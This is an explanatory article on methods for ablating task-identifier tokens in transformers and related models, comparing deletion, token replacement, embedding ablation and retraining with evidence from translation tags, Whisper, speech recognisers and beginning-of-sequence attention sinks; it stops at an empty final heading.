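# Removing a task-identifier token for ablation: deletion, replacement and embedding ablation

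## What a task-identifier token does and what removing it can show

A task-identifier token is a symbol in a neural network's input that specifies which of several tasks the network should perform on the rest of the input. Engineers use these tokens when they train one model for many tasks, such as translating into a dozen languages, where the correct output for a sentence depends on the target language. Most of these models are transformers, the type of network used in current language models.

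Researchers often want to know whether a trained model depends on this token. They usually test this with an ablation, in which they remove the token and compare performance before and after. There are several ways to remove a token, and each changes something besides the task information, such as the length of the input or the numbering of the remaining tokens. A result is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which removals lower performance even when the task information did not matter, and which hide a real dependence. Few researchers have compared the methods on a task-identifier token itself, so some of the evidence comes from other special tokens and, in one case, from image pixels.

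### Tokens, positions and activations

A transformer processes a sequence of tokens, usually words or pieces of words. It stores a list of numbers, called an embedding vector, for each token in its vocabulary. Designers can add tokens that don't correspond to any word, and many task identifiers are added this way. The model looks up each token's embedding in a table, so the identifier for a given task always enters the network as the same vector.

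The embedding lookup carries no information about word order, so the model also needs position information. Some models learn a separate vector for each position and add it to the token's embedding. Others use a fixed formula, and some encode the distance between two tokens during the attention step.

Attention is how tokens exchange information. For token *i*, an attention head computes a weight *a* for every token *j* within reach, and adds up their contributions:

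output*ᵢ* = Σ*ⱼ* *aᵢⱼ* *vⱼ*, where Σ*ⱼ* *aᵢⱼ* = 1

Here *vⱼ* is a vector that the head computes from token *j*. The weights always sum to one, so removing a token shifts its weight to the others. Suppose a head gives 60% of a token's attention to the task identifier. If we remove the identifier and the other attention scores stay the same, each remaining weight grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5.

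After attention, a feed-forward network transforms each token's vector separately. The resulting vectors are that layer's activations and the next layer's input. In models that generate text, a token can usually attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so all later tokens can attend to an identifier at the front.

Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*, studied small transformers trained on artificial data. Each input consisted of task tokens followed by six data tokens. Each task token stood for a function, such as a reordering of the data tokens or a one-for-one substitution of symbols. They drew the data tokens at random, so nothing in the data indicated which function to apply. Their analysis of the attention maps and activations suggests that attention layers select the task token and feed-forward layers then compute the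 function. If larger models work similarly, the task information soon spreads from the identifier into the activations of other tokens.

### Three identifiers in use

In Google's 2016 translation system the identifier was a tag at the start of the source sentence. Johnson, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System*, put "<2es>" in front of an English sentence to obtain Spanish. They did not mark the source language, because in almost all cases the words themselves gave enough evidence of it. The target language is different: an English sentence contains no clue that the user wants Spanish and not Japanese. Where a model had only one target language, the team left the tag out. (The network was an LSTM, an older recurrent design, with attention added. It was not a transformer.)

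Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, takes its identifier in a longer prompt. An encoder processes the audio, and a decoder writes the text. As Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, describe it, the decoder's input has the following order:

1. optionally, the transcript of the preceding speech;
2. a token that marks the start of the new transcript;
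3. one of 99 language tokens;
4. a task token, for either transcription or translation into English;
5. a token that switches timestamps off, if the user does not want them.

The output text comes next. Whisper was trained to predict every token, including the task token, except those in the preceding transcript. If an experimenter leaves the task token out of the prompt, the decoder may therefore generate it anyway, in which case the ablation has removed nothing. Deleting the token also shifts later tokens by one position, and Whisper's decoder learns a separate vector for each position. But the optional preceding transcript varies in length, so the task token's position varied during training. The shift is therefore probably a smaller departure from training for Whisper than for a model whose identifier always came first.

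Changing the task identifier can greatly change Whisper's output. Peng, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Prompting the Hidden Talent of Web-Scale Speech Models for Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, wanted Russian text from English speech, although OpenAI had trained the model to translate only into English. With the translation token in the prompt, Whisper produced English regardless of the language token, unless they restricted its vocabulary. With the Russian language token and the *transcription* token, it produced Russian and scored 45% better than with the default prompt. The two prompts had the same length and positions, so the gain came from the choice of task token.

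An identifier can also have no effect. According to a copy of the Whisper documentation on the code-hosting site GitLink, OpenAI did not train the "turbo" model for translation, and it returns text in the original language even when the user asks for a translation. Removing the translation token from turbo would presumably not hurt its performance, because the model never learned to use it.

In *MiniGPT-v2*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2023) describe a model that answers questions about images and uses six task identifiers in square brackets, including [vqa] for question answering, [caption] for describing an image and [refer] for locating an object. The identifier comes after the image and before the instruction. They added identifiers because instructions can be ambiguous. A user who asks for the location of the person in a red jacket might want the coordinates of a box or the words "upper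 right corner". In many other cases the wording of the question already indicates the task, so the model could perform the right task without an identifier. They also used no identifier for instructions unrelated to images, so a missing identifier was not entirely new to the model, though it may have come to signal a text-only request.

### Ways of removing the token

The methods are easiest to compare on one small input, [TASK] x1 x2 x3 x4, where [TASK] is the identifier and x1 to x4 are the material to process. The identifier has position number 0, and its place in the sequence is called the *slot*.

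*Deletion* takes the token out. The sequence becomes one shorter and the later tokens move up, unless the experimenter keeps their old position numbers.

*Token replacement* puts another vocabulary token in the identifier's slot. Common choices are the padding token, which normally fills out short sequences, a token for unknown words, some neutral wording, or another task's identifier. Another task's identifier also appears in that slot during training, but it supplies wrong information instead of none. Padding carries no task information, but many programs also block attention to it, which makes the result close to deleting the identifier while keeping the other tokens' original position numbers.

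*Embedding ablation* keeps the token's position and overwrites its vector, either at the input or at later layers. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) defines the common variants for any part of a model. If A(x) is the part's normal value on input x, *zero ablation* replaces it with 0, *mean ablation* replaces it with the average of A over a reference set of inputs, and *resample ablation* replaces it with A(x′), where x′ is another input drawn independently from that set.

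When a task identifier is ablated with a mean or resampled embedding, the reference set has to cover several tasks. At the input, the identifier's embedding is identical for all examples of one task. If the reference set contains only that task, the mean and any resampled embedding both equal the original vector, so the ablation changes nothing. The experimenter would then see no drop in performance and might wrongly conclude that the model does not need the token.

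The layer at which the experimenter overwrites the slot also matters. If the overwrite happens only at layer 6, tokens x1 to x4 keep any information they received from the identifier in the first five layers.

*Retraining without the token* means training a new model that never has the identifier in its input.

| Method | Sequence length | Position numbers of x1 to x4 | What is left in the slot |
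|---|---|---|---|
| None (original input) | 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | The identifier's vector |
| Deletion | 4 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | No slot; x1 has position 0 |
| Deletion, position numbers kept | 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | No slot; position 0 is empty |
| Token replacement | 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | The vector of another vocabulary token |
| Zero ablation | 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Zeros |
| Mean ablation | 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | An average over the reference set |
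| Resample ablation | 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | The slot's vector from another input |
| Retraining without the token | 4 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | No slot, in training or in testing |

### The effect and what goes into it

The basic measure is the same for all methods:

effect = score with the token − score after removal

A positive effect is a drop in performance. (Li and Janson measure loss, where lower is better, so they subtract in the opposite order.)

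Suppose a model scores 80 with its identifier and 50 after deletion. Lost task information may explain some of the 30-point drop, but deletion also has other effects. It removes a slot that was always present in training, so attention heads that gave that slot much of their weight now have to spread it over other tokens. It also moves x1 to x4 to new positions. Together, these changes may produce activations that are off-distribution, meaning unlike those in training, so that later layers compute on values they were never fitted to. If the experimenter repeated the deletion with the old position numbers and the score rose to 75, renumbering would account for 25 of the 30 points.

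These causes interact, so they need not add up to 30. Li and Janson make a coarser division. A replacement value can erase information the model needed, or it can insert misleading information, which they call "spoofing". Spoofing may lead the model to treat the input as a different one, as another task's identifier would, or it may create a conflict with the rest of the input that never occurred in training. Only the effect of erasing information is evidence about whether the model uses what the identifier carries. Li and Janson call this effect "deletion", although it can occur with any of the methods in the table.

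*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention often push a network's internal values away from their natural distribution. The shift can be harmless, or it can activate pathways that the network does not normally use. A follow-up, *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), points out that the two cases are hard to tell apart because nobody knows in advance which interventions on a real network succeed for the right reason. Whisper is an example where an unfamiliar input even helped. Peng and colleagues gave it two language tokens in a row, a prompt it never had in training, for recordings in which speakers mixed Mandarin and English. On one of the two datasets, the error rate fell from 45.3% to 36.9%.

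An effect near zero is ambiguous too, because the model may have recovered the task from the wording of the instruction or may have a default task. A model that always performs task A when the identifier is missing would show no drop on A, so the identifier would look useless if A were the only task tested, even though the model would fail completely on task B. Each task therefore has to be scored separately. Removing the identifier can even improve performance, as when Peng and colleagues removed Whisper's translation token and got better translations.

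### Content dependence and presence dependence

A model shows *content dependence* on the identifier if it needs the information the token carries, namely which task to perform. It shows *presence dependence* if it needs something plausible in the slot, whatever that is. *Spurious dependence* is a drop in performance that the removal method causes but a researcher mistakes for content dependence.

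Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026), in *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, made this distinction for register tokens, extra tokens that image models use as working space rather than to identify a task. Overwriting the registers with zeros caused large drops in performance. Overwriting them with averages, matched random noise or registers from other images left performance within about one percentage point of normal on classification, patch matching and segmentation. They concluded that the models needed plausible registers but not the exact values for each image.

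The same test is harder to run on a task identifier because a good replacement must look normal in the slot and carry no information about the task. If training always put one of six identifiers there, no replacement meets both requirements, since the other five specify different tasks and anything else is unfamiliar. Performance may therefore drop after a swap because the model followed the new identifier, or after zeroing because it was never trained with zeros in that position. Including some training examples with a neutral filler reduces the problem, but designers do not always do this.

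### Reliance in a trained model and value in training

Retraining without the identifier instead measures how much it helps a model learn. Chen and colleagues trained MiniGPT-v2 with and without identifiers for an equal number of steps and tested both versions on six sets of image questions. The version with identifiers averaged 49.8%, compared with 48.6% for the version without them, and was ahead on all six sets by between 0.6 and 2.4 points. This is decent evidence that identifiers help a little in training, but it doesn't show how the first version would perform if someone deleted [vqa] from its prompt. Its score might fall by far more than 1.2 points, since it never had to learn to answer those questions without the token.

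Some ablations that remove task tokens also change the architecture. *MDL* (2026) describes a recommendation system with task tokens and includes a variant without them, which performed worse. But that variant handled the different tasks through a separate component, a "task tower", so the experiment compares two multi-task designs and does not isolate the value of task information.

The answers to the two questions can differ greatly. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant value. A classifier trained on the original photographs fell from 76.7% accuracy to 0.5% on the altered ones, while new classifiers trained on the altered photographs reached 63.5%. Most of the information needed for classification had survived, but the original classifier could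 not use it in that form. Although pixels are not task identifiers, a model that loses a token it has always had could also fail when the remaining input contains most of the information it needs.

Hooker and colleagues recommend retraining for this reason, but they acknowledge its main weakness, that the retrained model is not the one under study. Their artificial example shows how much that can matter. Only four of its sixteen input features carry information about the answer. Removing the other twelve hurt the existing model but did no harm after retraining, and Hooker and colleagues treat the first result as misleading. However, the formula that generates the data adds a large shared noise term to all sixteen features, and a model can use the twelve uninformative ones to cancel it. The existing model may well have relied on those twelve, even though a new model could learn to do without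 them.

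## Deleting the target-language tag from translation models

Qu and Watanabe (2022), in *Adapting to Non-Centered Languages for Zero-shot Multilingual Translation*, removed the target-language tag both by deleting it at test time and by retraining without it, so the two methods can be compared on one task. In their models, the tag comes before the source sentence, as it did in Google's 2016 system.

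The IWSLT training data covered English, Italian, Dutch and Romanian, and every sentence pair had English on one side. Italian to English is a *supervised* direction because the data includes examples of it. Italian to Romanian is a *zero-shot* direction because the model saw both languages in training but never translations between them. The four languages give six zero-shot directions. These are the hardest test of the tag because the model was trained to translate Italian, Dutch and Romanian only into English.

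Qu and Watanabe measured quality with BLEU, which compares the output with a human reference translation:

BLEU = 100 × *b* × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4)

Here *pₙ* is the share of the output's *n*-word sequences that also occur in the reference, and *b* is a penalty for output shorter than the reference. A perfect match scores 100. A good translation into the wrong language scores close to zero because it shares almost no word sequences with the reference. Many studies therefore also report the *off-target ratio*, the percentage of outputs in a language other than the requested one. An automatic language detector counts these outputs, and Qu and Watanabe treat the ratio only as a rough guide.

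### Three models and two removals

The three models differ mainly in how the target language reaches the decoder. *Residual* is a standard transformer except that its encoder lacks a residual connection, a shortcut that adds a layer's input to its output. All languages share all of its weights. *SD* has the same altered encoder, but one of its decoder layers also contains a separate set of weights for each target language. *FCLL* has language-specific weights in every decoder layer. To translate into Italian, the program uses the Italian set.

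The table gives average BLEU over the six zero-shot directions.

| Model | With the tag | Tag omitted at test time | Retrained without the tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual | 20.74 | Not tested | 0.56 |
| SD | 21.16 | 19.16 | 19.46 |
| FCLL | 21.00 | 20.60 | 20.85 |

Omitting the tag at test time lowered FCLL's score by between 0.08 BLEU (Italian to Dutch) and 0.87 BLEU (Dutch to Italian), and SD's by between 1.40 and 2.59. After retraining, FCLL and SD again scored nearly as well as before, while Residual could no longer translate in the zero-shot directions.

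For FCLL and SD, retraining gained only about 0.3 BLEU over simply omitting the tag. That gap may be noise, because when Qu and Watanabe trained each model five times from different random starting points, the zero-shot averages had a standard deviation of 0.23 for SD and 0.27 for FCLL. So the unfamiliarity of an input without a tag does not seem to have harmed these models much, even though omitting the tag also moved every source word up one position.

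### The target language by another route

Deleting the tag in FCLL does not delete the task information, because the language-specific weights also supply it. With the tag gone, the program still selects the Italian weights in each decoder layer. The drop of at most 0.87 BLEU therefore measures only what the tag adds to information the decoder already has, and does not show that a translation model can work without information about the target language.

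SD receives that signal in only one layer, so all earlier layers have to rely on the tag. This probably explains why SD lost more, and Qu and Watanabe conclude that additional language-specific layers make a model more robust. However, SD and FCLL also have different encoders, which may account for some of the difference.

Residual gets the target language only from the tag, so no amount of training could have taught the tagless version to choose correctly. Its 0.56 BLEU reflects the information missing from the input and doesn't show how the original Residual used its tag. Omitting the tag from the original model at test time would have shown this, but the table doesn't include that test.

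The supervised scores fit this explanation. Residual's average on the supervised directions fell from 32.57 to 23.72, a large drop but not a collapse. Half of these directions are into English, and a model can learn without a tag that Italian, Dutch and Romanian sentences are always translated into English. An English sentence has three possible target languages, and without the tag nothing in the input indicates which one to use.

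Other designs partly duplicate the tag. The language converter strategy (LCS), for example, signals the language in more than one part of the network. *LCS* (2024) reports that removing the decoder-side tag lowered zero-shot quality by 0.17 BLEU on one dataset and 3.00 on another, so the same removal can look harmless or substantial depending on the data.

The model's output can also come to duplicate the tag's information as the model writes. Johnson and colleagues suggest that their decoder attends less to the tag as the sentence proceeds, and that the words already written then determine the language. If so, removing the tag after the first few words would have little effect, even though the model needed it to begin.

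### Attention to the tag

Qu and Watanabe also plotted FCLL's self-attention weights for one sentence translated from Romanian to Italian, and the tag dominated the map. They describe it as the Romanian tag, although the target was Italian, so one of the labels is probably a mistake. They suggest that such a strong tag might disturb the representation of the words. When they omitted the tag at test time, the weights among the words resembled those of the model trained without tags.

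The map shows that FCLL gave the tag a lot of attention in this sentence, but not that the translation depended on it. The omission test suggests that it did not, since FCLL lost only 0.37 BLEU in the same direction, Romanian to Italian. A head may put a lot of weight on a token and take very little useful information from it. The resemblance after omission is also partly due to attention weights summing to one, because the tag's weight had to go to the words.

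Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Language Tags Matter for Zero-Shot Neural Machine Translation*, draw a stronger conclusion from similar evidence. They trained models with the tags in four different arrangements and plotted the attention for one Russian sentence translated into Italian. In the arrangement with the best zero-shot scores, the decoder attended to the target tag throughout the sentence. In two of the others, attention to it faded after a few words. They took this to confirm that the best arrangement helps a model distinguish target languages. That may be correct, but FCLL is a counterexample to inferring high dependence from high attention, and one sentence per model is weak evidence.

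### The report that everything turns into English

A model without its tag may also fall back on a default task. Qu, Ding and Watanabe (2024) state in a footnote in *Languages Transferred Within the Encoder* that if the tag is missing at inference, the model translates any source sentence into English, a finding they attribute to Qu and Watanabe (2022).

The closest experiments in the 2022 paper don't quite match this description. FCLL and SD had their tags removed at inference, but they can't have switched to English, because they scored 19 to 23 BLEU and English output would have scored close to zero. The retrained Residual very likely produced English from Italian, Dutch and Romanian, because it had only learned to translate those languages into English. But that model never had a tag, and Qu and Watanabe did not report its off-target ratio.

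Qu and Watanabe do document a fallback in a third experiment, though the output was Dutch and the tag was still in the input. They used an SD model trained on Triangle, a dataset with no central language, in which Italian sentences had Dutch translations but never German ones. They switched off the language-specific weights and asked for German. For an Italian test sentence about a "fourth priority", the attention that people should pay to new risks, the model returned a fluent Dutch sentence beginning "de vierde prioriteit is de aandacht", despite the German tag.

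The footnote's claim is still plausible for an ordinary model with shared weights and English-centred training. In *On the Off-Target Problem of Zero-Shot Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2023) trained such a model on English paired with ten other languages and tested it on 90 zero-shot directions. Even with the tag in place, 29% of the translations came out in the wrong language. Of these, 77% were in English and another 15% were copies of the source sentence. Their explanation is that the decoder defaults to English when the signal from the encoder is unclear, because it produced English far more often than any other language in training. Deleting the tag would presumably make that signal even less clear, but they did not test this.

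*When Less Language is More* (2025) reports a similar effect in current language models. The experiment subtracted language-specific components from the models' activations instead of removing a tag. As more components were removed, the models answered in English more often, even when the prompt was in another language.

### Scoring the language separately from the quality

In the Triangle experiment, BLEU alone would have been misleading. After switching off the language-specific weights, Qu and Watanabe scored the zero-shot output twice, first against references in the requested language and then against references in the language the model had learned to produce from that source.

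| Source language | Intact model, requested language | Weights off, requested language | Weights off, trained language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 18.44 | 0.64 | 24.85 |
| Dutch | 19.80 | 0.75 | 24.46 |
| German | 16.36 | 1.02 | 25.49 |

The model looks broken on the first scoring, but on the second it translates about as well as it does in its supervised directions, where it still reached 25 to 26 BLEU with the weights off. It could still translate but had lost the ability to choose the language. In a deletion experiment, a fall to 0.6 BLEU alone can't distinguish this from a model that outputs nonsense. Fluent Dutch suggests that the missing part carried the choice of task, whereas nonsense would suggest that the removal had disrupted the computation in general, so the dependence could be spurious.

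An off-target ratio measures how often the model performed a different task, but it does not distinguish a fluent English translation from an untranslated copy of the source. It therefore needs to be paired with a quality score for the language the model actually produced.

Recent work on large language models gives a further reason to keep the scores apart. In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads that matter for translation in several families of open models. They gave each model five example translations, then replaced these either with translations into a mixture of languages, which removed the cue to the target language but preserved the meaning, or with random sentences in the correct language, which preserved the cue but removed the meaning. They then restored individual heads to their normal activations and measured how much the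 model's prediction of the correct next word recovered.

Mostly different heads stood out for the two kinds of damage, with only 5 to 10 in each case. When Lasnier and colleagues set the language heads to zero, the models could no longer produce the right target language. When they zeroed the meaning heads instead, the translations were still in the right language but their quality fell. So choosing the language and translating are at least partly separate inside these models, and an ablation can damage either one.

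In a strong example from the same study, task information reached the model through its activations rather than the text of the prompt. Lasnier and colleagues averaged the activations of the important heads over prompts with examples, then added these averages while the model processed a prompt that contained the source sentence but no instruction or mention of a language. Steering about 1% of the heads of each kind was enough to produce translations comparable in quality to those produced with explicit instructions. An experimenter who saw only the prompt would wrongly conclude that the model did not need to be told its task.

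### When the source language gives the task away

The choice of test directions can also hide dependence on the tag. *Improved Zero-shot Neural Machine Translation via Ignoring Spurious Correlations* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes how the decoder can learn to ignore the tag when the input language predicts the output language. This can happen if, for example, Spanish appears in the training data only as a source and always with English as the target. Deleting the tag would then do no harm to Spanish-to-English translation, and asking for French would fail even with the tag present.

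Wu and colleagues found that supervised scores are a poor guide to how the arrangement of tags affects zero-shot translation. On IWSLT17, their four arrangements had nearly the same supervised averages, between 32.30 and 32.56 BLEU. In the zero-shot directions, the averages ranged from 1.98 to 16.00 BLEU, and the off-target ratio from 94.14% down to 9.16%. The worst arrangement placed a source-language tag next to the target tag, while the best used only the target tag, in front of the source sentence.

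ElNokrashy, Hendy and colleagues (2022), in *Language Tokens*, obtained a different result with source tags, using far more data: 3.35 billion sentence pairs in ten European languages. Their baseline had only the target tag in the encoder. Adding a source tag to the encoder and a second target tag to the decoder lowered the off-target ratio in zero-shot directions from 29.36% to 1.69%. In directions to or from English, the ratio hardly changed (0.14% against 0.15%). They suggest that the baseline had implicitly learned to assume an English source whenever the target was not English. The difference from Wu and colleagues' result may come from the extra decoder tag or the amount of data. In both studies, tests on supervised directions would have missed the effect on zero-shot translation.

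If deleting the tag does not affect Italian-to-English translation, this is weak evidence that the model does not depend on the tag, because the Italian words already determine the task. Translation from English into several languages is a better test, as are zero-shot directions that the intact model can handle.

### Current speech models

Speech recognition models have a second source of information about the language, even without special layers, because the recording itself shows which language the speaker is using. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), which presents a recogniser for more than 1,600 languages, includes the clearest recent test of how this affects an ablation. The model can take a code for the language and script as an extra input. The paper compares versions trained with the code on 0%, 20%, 50% or 100% of the samples, evaluating them with and without it. The scores are character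 error rates in percent, so lower is better.

| Training samples with the code | FLEURS-102, code given | FLEURS-102, no code | Common Voice, code given | Common Voice, no code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 7.9 | – | 11.3 |
| 20% | 7.6 | 7.4 | 8.2 | 11.8 |
| 50% | 7.1 | 7.5 | 7.9 | 11.8 |
| 100% | 6.9 | 34.7 | 6.9 | 45.1 |

The model that always had the language code in training went from 6.9% to 34.7% on FLEURS-102 when the code was missing. The model that never had the code scored 7.9%, only 1 point worse than the best result, so nearly all the information the code supplies was available in the audio. The always-tagged model had never had to extract it. The 27.8-point increase therefore shows that this model depends on the code, but it is only weak evidence of what the task requires.

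Results from the version trained with the code half the time are easier to interpret, because its training also included inputs without the code. Without the code, it lost 0.4 points on FLEURS-102 and 3.9 on Common Voice. These figures are much better estimates of how much the language information helps a model that can also work without it. The developers chose this 50% setting for their final system.

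They also found that the accuracy gains from the code came largely from recordings that the model would otherwise have transcribed in the wrong language or script. An average error rate conceals this off-target problem. If a transcript in the wrong script counts as 100% error, the always-tagged model's 34.7% error rate could mean that about 30% of the recordings came out in the wrong script while the rest were as accurate as before, or that every transcript got worse. *Omnilingual ASR* does not distinguish between these possibilities for that model.

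Other recent systems leave out the tag from the start. *Polyglot-Lion* (2026) describes a speech recogniser for four languages of Singapore that was trained without language tags, because speakers there often mix languages, and is highly accurate in all four. In *From Sinhala to Dhivehi* (2026), a model fine-tuned on two related languages with little data did much better without language tokens than with them. According to the study, the tokens separated the languages too much, so the model shared less between them. Both results concern the tag's value in training.

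Written input can contain much less evidence of the language. *LatPhon* (2025) presents a small model that converts spelling into speech sounds for English and five Romance languages. Removing the language token and its embedding raised the average error from 3.5% to 25.1%. The same letters often stand for different sounds in different languages, and a single word may not be enough to identify the language. Errors ranged from 7.6% in Spanish to 43.4% in English. The model may have fallen back on Spanish-like pronunciation, or it may have recognised Spanish words more easily by their spelling. Distinguishing these explanations would require checking which language's rules the wrong answers follow.

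## Deleting a token that carries no task information: the beginning-of-sequence token

Many language models read a special token before every text, the beginning-of-sequence token or BOS. It is the same on every input, so it can't tell a model which task to perform. If deleting BOS lowers performance, the cause must be something else, such as the shorter sequence, the new positions of the other tokens, or the attention that BOS used to receive. Researchers can therefore use it as a control for deleting a task identifier. (BOS does carry one fact, that a text starts here, but this hardly helps a model predict the five-hundredth word.)

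### The same deletion after different training

In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) trained small language models that differed in where BOS appeared during training. Each model had about 120 million parameters and an architecture like that of Meta's Llama 2, and was trained on 30 billion tokens of text. The researchers tested each model on 100 unseen texts of 512 to 2,048 tokens, with and without BOS.

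The training formats differ in how they pack documents. Developers usually join documents into one long stream and cut it into pieces of equal length, here 2,048 tokens, so a piece can contain parts of several documents. With plain *causal masking*, a token can attend to all earlier tokens in the piece, including those from unrelated documents. With *intra-document masking*, it can attend only to earlier tokens in its own document. Developers can put BOS before each document or once at the start of each piece, where all tokens in the piece can attend to it.

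| Masking | BOS in training | Loss with BOS | Loss without BOS | Sink measure with BOS | Sink measure without BOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Never | 2.69 | 2.70 | 65.10% | 65.15% |
| Causal | Always first in the piece | 2.69 | 7.56 | 90.84% | 0.05% |
| Intra-document | Before each document | 2.67 | 2.68 | 83.33% | 50.24% |
| Intra-document | Always first in the piece | 2.67 | 7.78 | 90.56% | 0.00% |

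(In the first row, the end-of-document token stood in for BOS during the test.)

The loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. Raising *e* to the power of the loss gives the *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between. When the loss rises from 2.69 to 7.56, the perplexity rises from about 15 to about 1,900. The dependence here is entirely spurious, but if the deleted token had been a task identifier, most researchers would have read the same rise as strong evidence that the model needed to know its task. The same deletion raised the loss by only 0.01 in a model that had BOS before each document, so the size of the increase depends more on the training format than on the information in the token. The type of masking made little difference, since both models with BOS fixed at the front collapsed.

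### Attention sinks

The last two columns of the table concern *attention sinks*, tokens that absorb a head's surplus attention. The sink measure is the percentage of attention heads that give the first token more than 30% of their attention on average.

Sinks are useful because a head's attention weights must sum to one, even when nothing in the text is relevant to that head. Suppose a head gives weight *a* to the sink, whose value vector is *v*. Let *m* be the average of the other tokens' value vectors, weighted in proportion to the attention they receive. Then

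output = *a v* + (1 − *a*) *m*

If *v* is close to zero, the output is about (1 − *a*) *m*, so a head with *a* = 0.9 adds only a tenth of *m* to the token it is updating. If the other attention scores stay the same, deleting the sink makes the output equal to *m*, which is ten times as large. Later layers then receive this larger output from a head that was effectively switched off.

Barbero and colleagues found a clear example in the first layer of Gemma 7B. One head attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to BOS. In their example, BOS had the smallest value vector and the apostrophe had the largest, so the head does almost nothing unless the previous token is an apostrophe. They argue that sinks also prevent *over-mixing*, in which repeated averaging across layers makes the tokens' representations too similar. When they deleted BOS from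 Gemma 7B's input, attention spread more evenly, and changing one word ("greatest" to "best") altered the other tokens' representations much more. Their theory predicts stronger sinks in larger models. In Llama 3.1, the share of heads that gave BOS at least 80% of their attention was 46% in the 8-billion-parameter version and 78% in the 405-billion-parameter version.

This also explains why removing a sink head and removing the sink token can give opposite results. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that many sink heads can be pruned with little harm, even in models that degrade badly without BOS. Pruning such a head removes an output that was already close to zero, but deleting its sink token causes the head to add a large output.

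The training format matters because a model can only rely on an attention sink that is consistently present. If BOS is always the first token, the model can tie the sink to BOS's particular vector because it is never trained with another token in that position. If BOS is placed before each document, splitting the stream into training sequences leaves many that begin in the middle of a document. With intra-document masking, the tokens in that partial document cannot attend to any BOS, so the model has to learn to use an ordinary first token as its sink. This probably explains why deleting BOS was harmless after this kind of training.

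The training objective also affects how much attention the first token receives. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) compares eight-layer models trained on the same data with the loss computed either at every position or only on the answer. The first token received 31.6% of the attention with the loss at every position and 4.9% with the loss only on the answer, while recall was nearly the same. A model trained only on its answers may therefore have little sink for deletion to remove. The share also varied between three training runs that computed the loss at every position and differed only in their random seed, ending at 45.5%, 8.9% and 40.5%. Experimenters therefore can't tell from the architecture whether a task identifier has become a sink, and have to measure it in the model they are studying.

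### Gemma, Llama and Mistral

Published models vary as much as the small ones. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, measured perplexity with and without BOS in a wide range of models. The table gives some of their results on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

| Model | With BOS | Without BOS |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 6.40 | 311,000,000 |
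| Gemma 2 2B | 8.05 | 57.14 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.38 | 122.60 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 9.79 | 11.67 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.88 | 8.47 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 5.49 | 14.35 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9.07 | 9.07 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.99 | 5.00 |
| OPT 6.7B | 10.99 | 10.97 |
| GPT-2 | 30.42 | 30.22 |

Guessing at random would give a perplexity equal to the size of the vocabulary, about 256,000 for Gemma 7B. Without BOS, that model's perplexity was far higher, which means it gave high probability to wrong tokens. Removing BOS harmed the second and third generations of Gemma less, and within each of those two generations it harmed the largest model most.

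In the first two generations, deleting BOS also eliminated *massive activations*, a few values in the model's internal vectors that exceed 100 and are at least 1,000 times the median. Attention tends to concentrate on the tokens that carry them. In Gemma 3, deleting BOS made these activations smaller but did not eliminate them. Owen and colleagues did not identify what caused the differences between generations. The training format is a plausible explanation, because the first two generations behave like the small models that always had BOS in front.

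Researchers disagree about what deletion does to the sink. In *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) criticise the sink measure used by Barbero and colleagues because it averages over all layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, deleting BOS lowered the measure from 93.7% to 89.4%, but when they left out the first two layers, deletion hardly changed it (95.39% against 95.35%). The model had formed a new sink on the first ordinary word within two layers, so an attention map from a later layer would look normal even without BOS.

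This criticism may apply to the small model whose measure fell from 83% to 50%. It can't explain the fall to 0.05%, because an average that low leaves almost no sink heads in any layer. Peng, Li and colleagues describe Llama as a model for which BOS was always visible as the first token, which seems to match the format that led to collapse. However, Barbero and colleagues cite the Llama 3 report as a source for intra-document masking, and the small model trained with that masking and BOS before each document also performed well without BOS. The two sets of results are therefore probably compatible.

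Researchers also disagree about whether a model needs the sink. Deleting BOS from Mistral 7B lowered the sink measure from 87.5% to 1.9%, but the loss improved slightly, from 2.44 to 2.39. Peng, Li and colleagues attribute this to Mistral's sliding-window attention, in which each token can attend only to a limited stretch of recent text. In long texts, later tokens cannot attend to BOS, so Mistral must have learned other ways to switch heads off.

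The sink may also have moved to a later token, where measuring only the first position would miss it. Owen and colleagues found that Mistral still had massive activations without BOS, and that setting them to zero raised perplexity from 5.00 to 1.8 million. In a Llama-style model they trained, deleting BOS split the attention between the first word and the full stop. Something similar may happen in Mistral, but this is a guess.

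A long test text can also hide an effect. Peng, Li and colleagues used texts of at most 64 tokens and found that deleting BOS raised the loss of Llama 3.2 1B from 3.22 to 3.32. Owen and colleagues used 4,096 tokens and found no change in the same model. If deletion affects only the first 64 tokens, the total increase in loss is about 0.10 × 64 = 6.4. Averaged over 4,096 tokens, that is 0.0016 per token, which would raise the perplexity only from 9.07 to 9.08. The comparison is rough because the texts came from different collections. But an experimenter who deletes a task identifier and averages over long outputs could similarly miss a real failure at the start.

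### The token and the first position

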